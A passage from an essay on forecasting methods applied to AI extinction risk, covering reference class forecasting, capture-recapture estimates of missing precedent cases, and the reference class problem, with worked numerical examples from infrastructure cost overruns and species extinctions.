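He combines them by starting with equal weights, reducing the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another, and making exceptions where he thinks the intuitive case is strong enough. He gives the species class the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the rest far less. He invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and change the weights.

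His choice of average matters even more than the weights. An ordinary weighted average gives 3.75%, while a geometric average, which very small estimates pull down much further, gives 0.03%. Across different methods, his figures for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his estimates of the share of humanity's resources such an AI would control run from 5% to 60%. These ranges are too wide to settle an argument, but they do rule out some confident positions, because extinction is less likely than not on most of his classes and too likely to ignore on several.

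### Reference class forecasting

Daniel Kahneman recounted how he and some colleagues planned a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar groups had done, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert hadn't used this knowledge in his own forecast. The book took eight years. Planners of roads and railways have gone furthest in putting such base rates to practical use.

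Kahneman called a forecast built from the details of the project the *inside view*, and one built from the record of similar projects the *outside view*. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called *reference class forecasting*. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* and his other papers divide it into steps, which go roughly as follows:

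1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Record how they turned out, for instance how far each went over budget.
3. Guess where the new project will fall in that distribution.
4. Judge how reliable such guesses usually are, as a correlation $r$ between guesses and results.
5. Move the guess towards the class average:

$$\text{forecast}=\text{average}+r\times(\text{guess}-\text{average}).$$

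*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Suppose the planners of a new railway expect an overrun of 5%, and such guesses have a correlation of 0.3 with actual overruns. Their forecast should be 45 + 0.3 × (5 − 45), or 33%. If the correlation were zero, it should be 45%. As *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains, this method also widens the range of the forecast to match the range among comparable past projects, because planners usually underestimate their uncertainty as well as the cost.

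In practice, planners often skip the guess and use the distribution to set an uplift, the percentage they add to a cost estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) does this with records of 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. Road planners who accept a 50% chance of going over budget add about 15%, and those who accept only a 20% chance add 32%.

The evidence that reference class forecasting works is fairly good, though thinner than its reputation suggests. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, noted that there was little empirical evidence of its accuracy while more and more organisations were adopting it. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) later tested it on real projects against the most common traditional methods, including computer simulation of possible costs, and it performed best for both cost and time. *The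 processes of public megaproject cost estimation: The inaccuracy of reference class forecasting* disputes its accuracy.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared Britain, which uses the method, with the United States. The share of projects finished within budget was 12% above target in Britain and 17% below target in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Beating the target also isn't quite the same as forecasting accurately, because if planners aim for an 80% chance of staying within budget and 90% of projects do, the uplifts were somewhat too large.

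A rail planner can draw on dozens of finished projects, each with a budget and a final cost. Precedents for a new technology are seldom as numerous or as clear in their outcomes. A reference class made only of finished projects also leaves out the abandoned ones, whereas the expert in the textbook story remembered the groups that gave up.

### Estimating the missing cases

When no full list exists, two incomplete lists can show roughly how many cases are missing. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, using a method called *capture-recapture*. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a new catch are marked.

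Maas has about 160 candidate cases of abandoned or delayed technologies. Suppose somebody who had never seen his list compiled another 60 by the same definition, and 24 of them were also on his. Maas has then found 24 of the 60, or 40%. If that holds for cases in general, his 160 are 40% of the total, which must be about 400:

$$N=\frac{160\times 60}{24}=400.$$

Together, the two lists contain 196 different cases, so about 200 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, the total could plausibly be between about 290 and 500.

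The calculation assumes that every case is equally easy to find, or at least that what makes a case easy for one compiler to find doesn't make it easy for the other. That is unlikely for precedents. Suppose there are really 800 cases, of which 240 are famous.

| | All cases | On Maas's list | On the new list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 240 | 120 | 46 | 23 |
| Obscure | 560 | 40 | 14 | 1 |
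| Total | 800 | 160 | 60 | 24 |

Both compilers find the famous cases more easily, so their lists overlap more than they should, and the formula still gives 400, half the true number. Estimating the famous and obscure cases separately gives the right answers, 120 × 46 / 23 = 240 and 40 × 14 / 1 = 560. But the second estimate depends on a single shared case. With two, it would be 280, and with none, there would be no estimate.

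The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if one compiler read only American archives and the other only Russian ones, because their lists would share few cases. The method can't count technologies that left no documents, since no compiler could list them.

The two studies of technological jumps give a rough real example. AI Impacts covered 21 areas, Sempere covered 50 technologies, and they had eight in common. The formula implies about 131 technologies in total, but Singh and colleagues found 1,757 in American patents alone. Part of the gap exists because patent categories are much finer. Most of the rest probably exists because people asked to think of technologies tend to think of the same ones.

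### The reference class problem

Even a complete and honestly coded list of cases may not be the right list. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the problem with a fifty-year-old man who has tuberculosis. Records of fifty-year-olds give one probability that he will live another ten years, and records of people with tuberculosis give a different one. Records of fifty-year-olds with tuberculosis seem a better match, but he also has an occupation, a home town and a family history, and an insurer who keeps narrowing the class to match them will eventually be left with only him and no statistics to use.

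The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class affects everyone, including people who treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. They still have to decide which evidence should guide their beliefs, which raises the same question. He answers that conditional probability is the basic kind. A man has one chance of surviving given his age and another given his illness, and no further figure is simply his chance.

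Freitas-Groff's species class shows how much the choice of reference class can change an estimate. About half of the world's species of very large animals, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans reached them. If the reference class is humans, the estimate is 50%. If it is the eight living species of great ape, of which only humans are known to have caused extinctions, the average is 6.25%. If it is the roughly 450 species of primate, the average is 0.11%.

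Critics call the resulting arguments "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but doesn't find the objection very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That seems right, and it is a reason to publish every class tried. Two people who disagree about extinction can then see that they disagree about whether a new AI is more like humans or more like a typical primate, and can discuss that question.

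There is also no agreed unit for "a technology". Nuclear power could be one case, or one for each type of reactor, or one for each country. Freitas-Groff's estimate from threatening inventions depends heavily on this. He begins with a weak assumption, equivalent to having already seen half an extinction in one invention, so after $n$ inventions without an extinction the estimate is

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

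Counting seven broad categories of threatening invention gives about 6%, while splitting the same history into 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The evidence is the same in both cases, and his own figures for this class range from 0.6% to 6.3%. Counting per year or per unit of money spent avoids some of this problem, because a year has a fixed length that can't be changed to suit an argument.

Finally, a sample of realistic size almost never contains the outcomes people fear most. If one technology in 1,000 led to a global catastrophe, a random sample of 50 would have a 5% chance of including one. Finding none in 50 rules out only rates above about 6%, at the 95% level. Even finding none in all 1,757 patent categories would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.17%. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that in construction, too, the outside view may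 miss extreme results that have no precedent. Human extinction can't appear in any sample, so an estimate of that risk has to come mainly from working out how it could happen, as nuclear engineers do when they trace how a stuck valve could lead to a meltdown.
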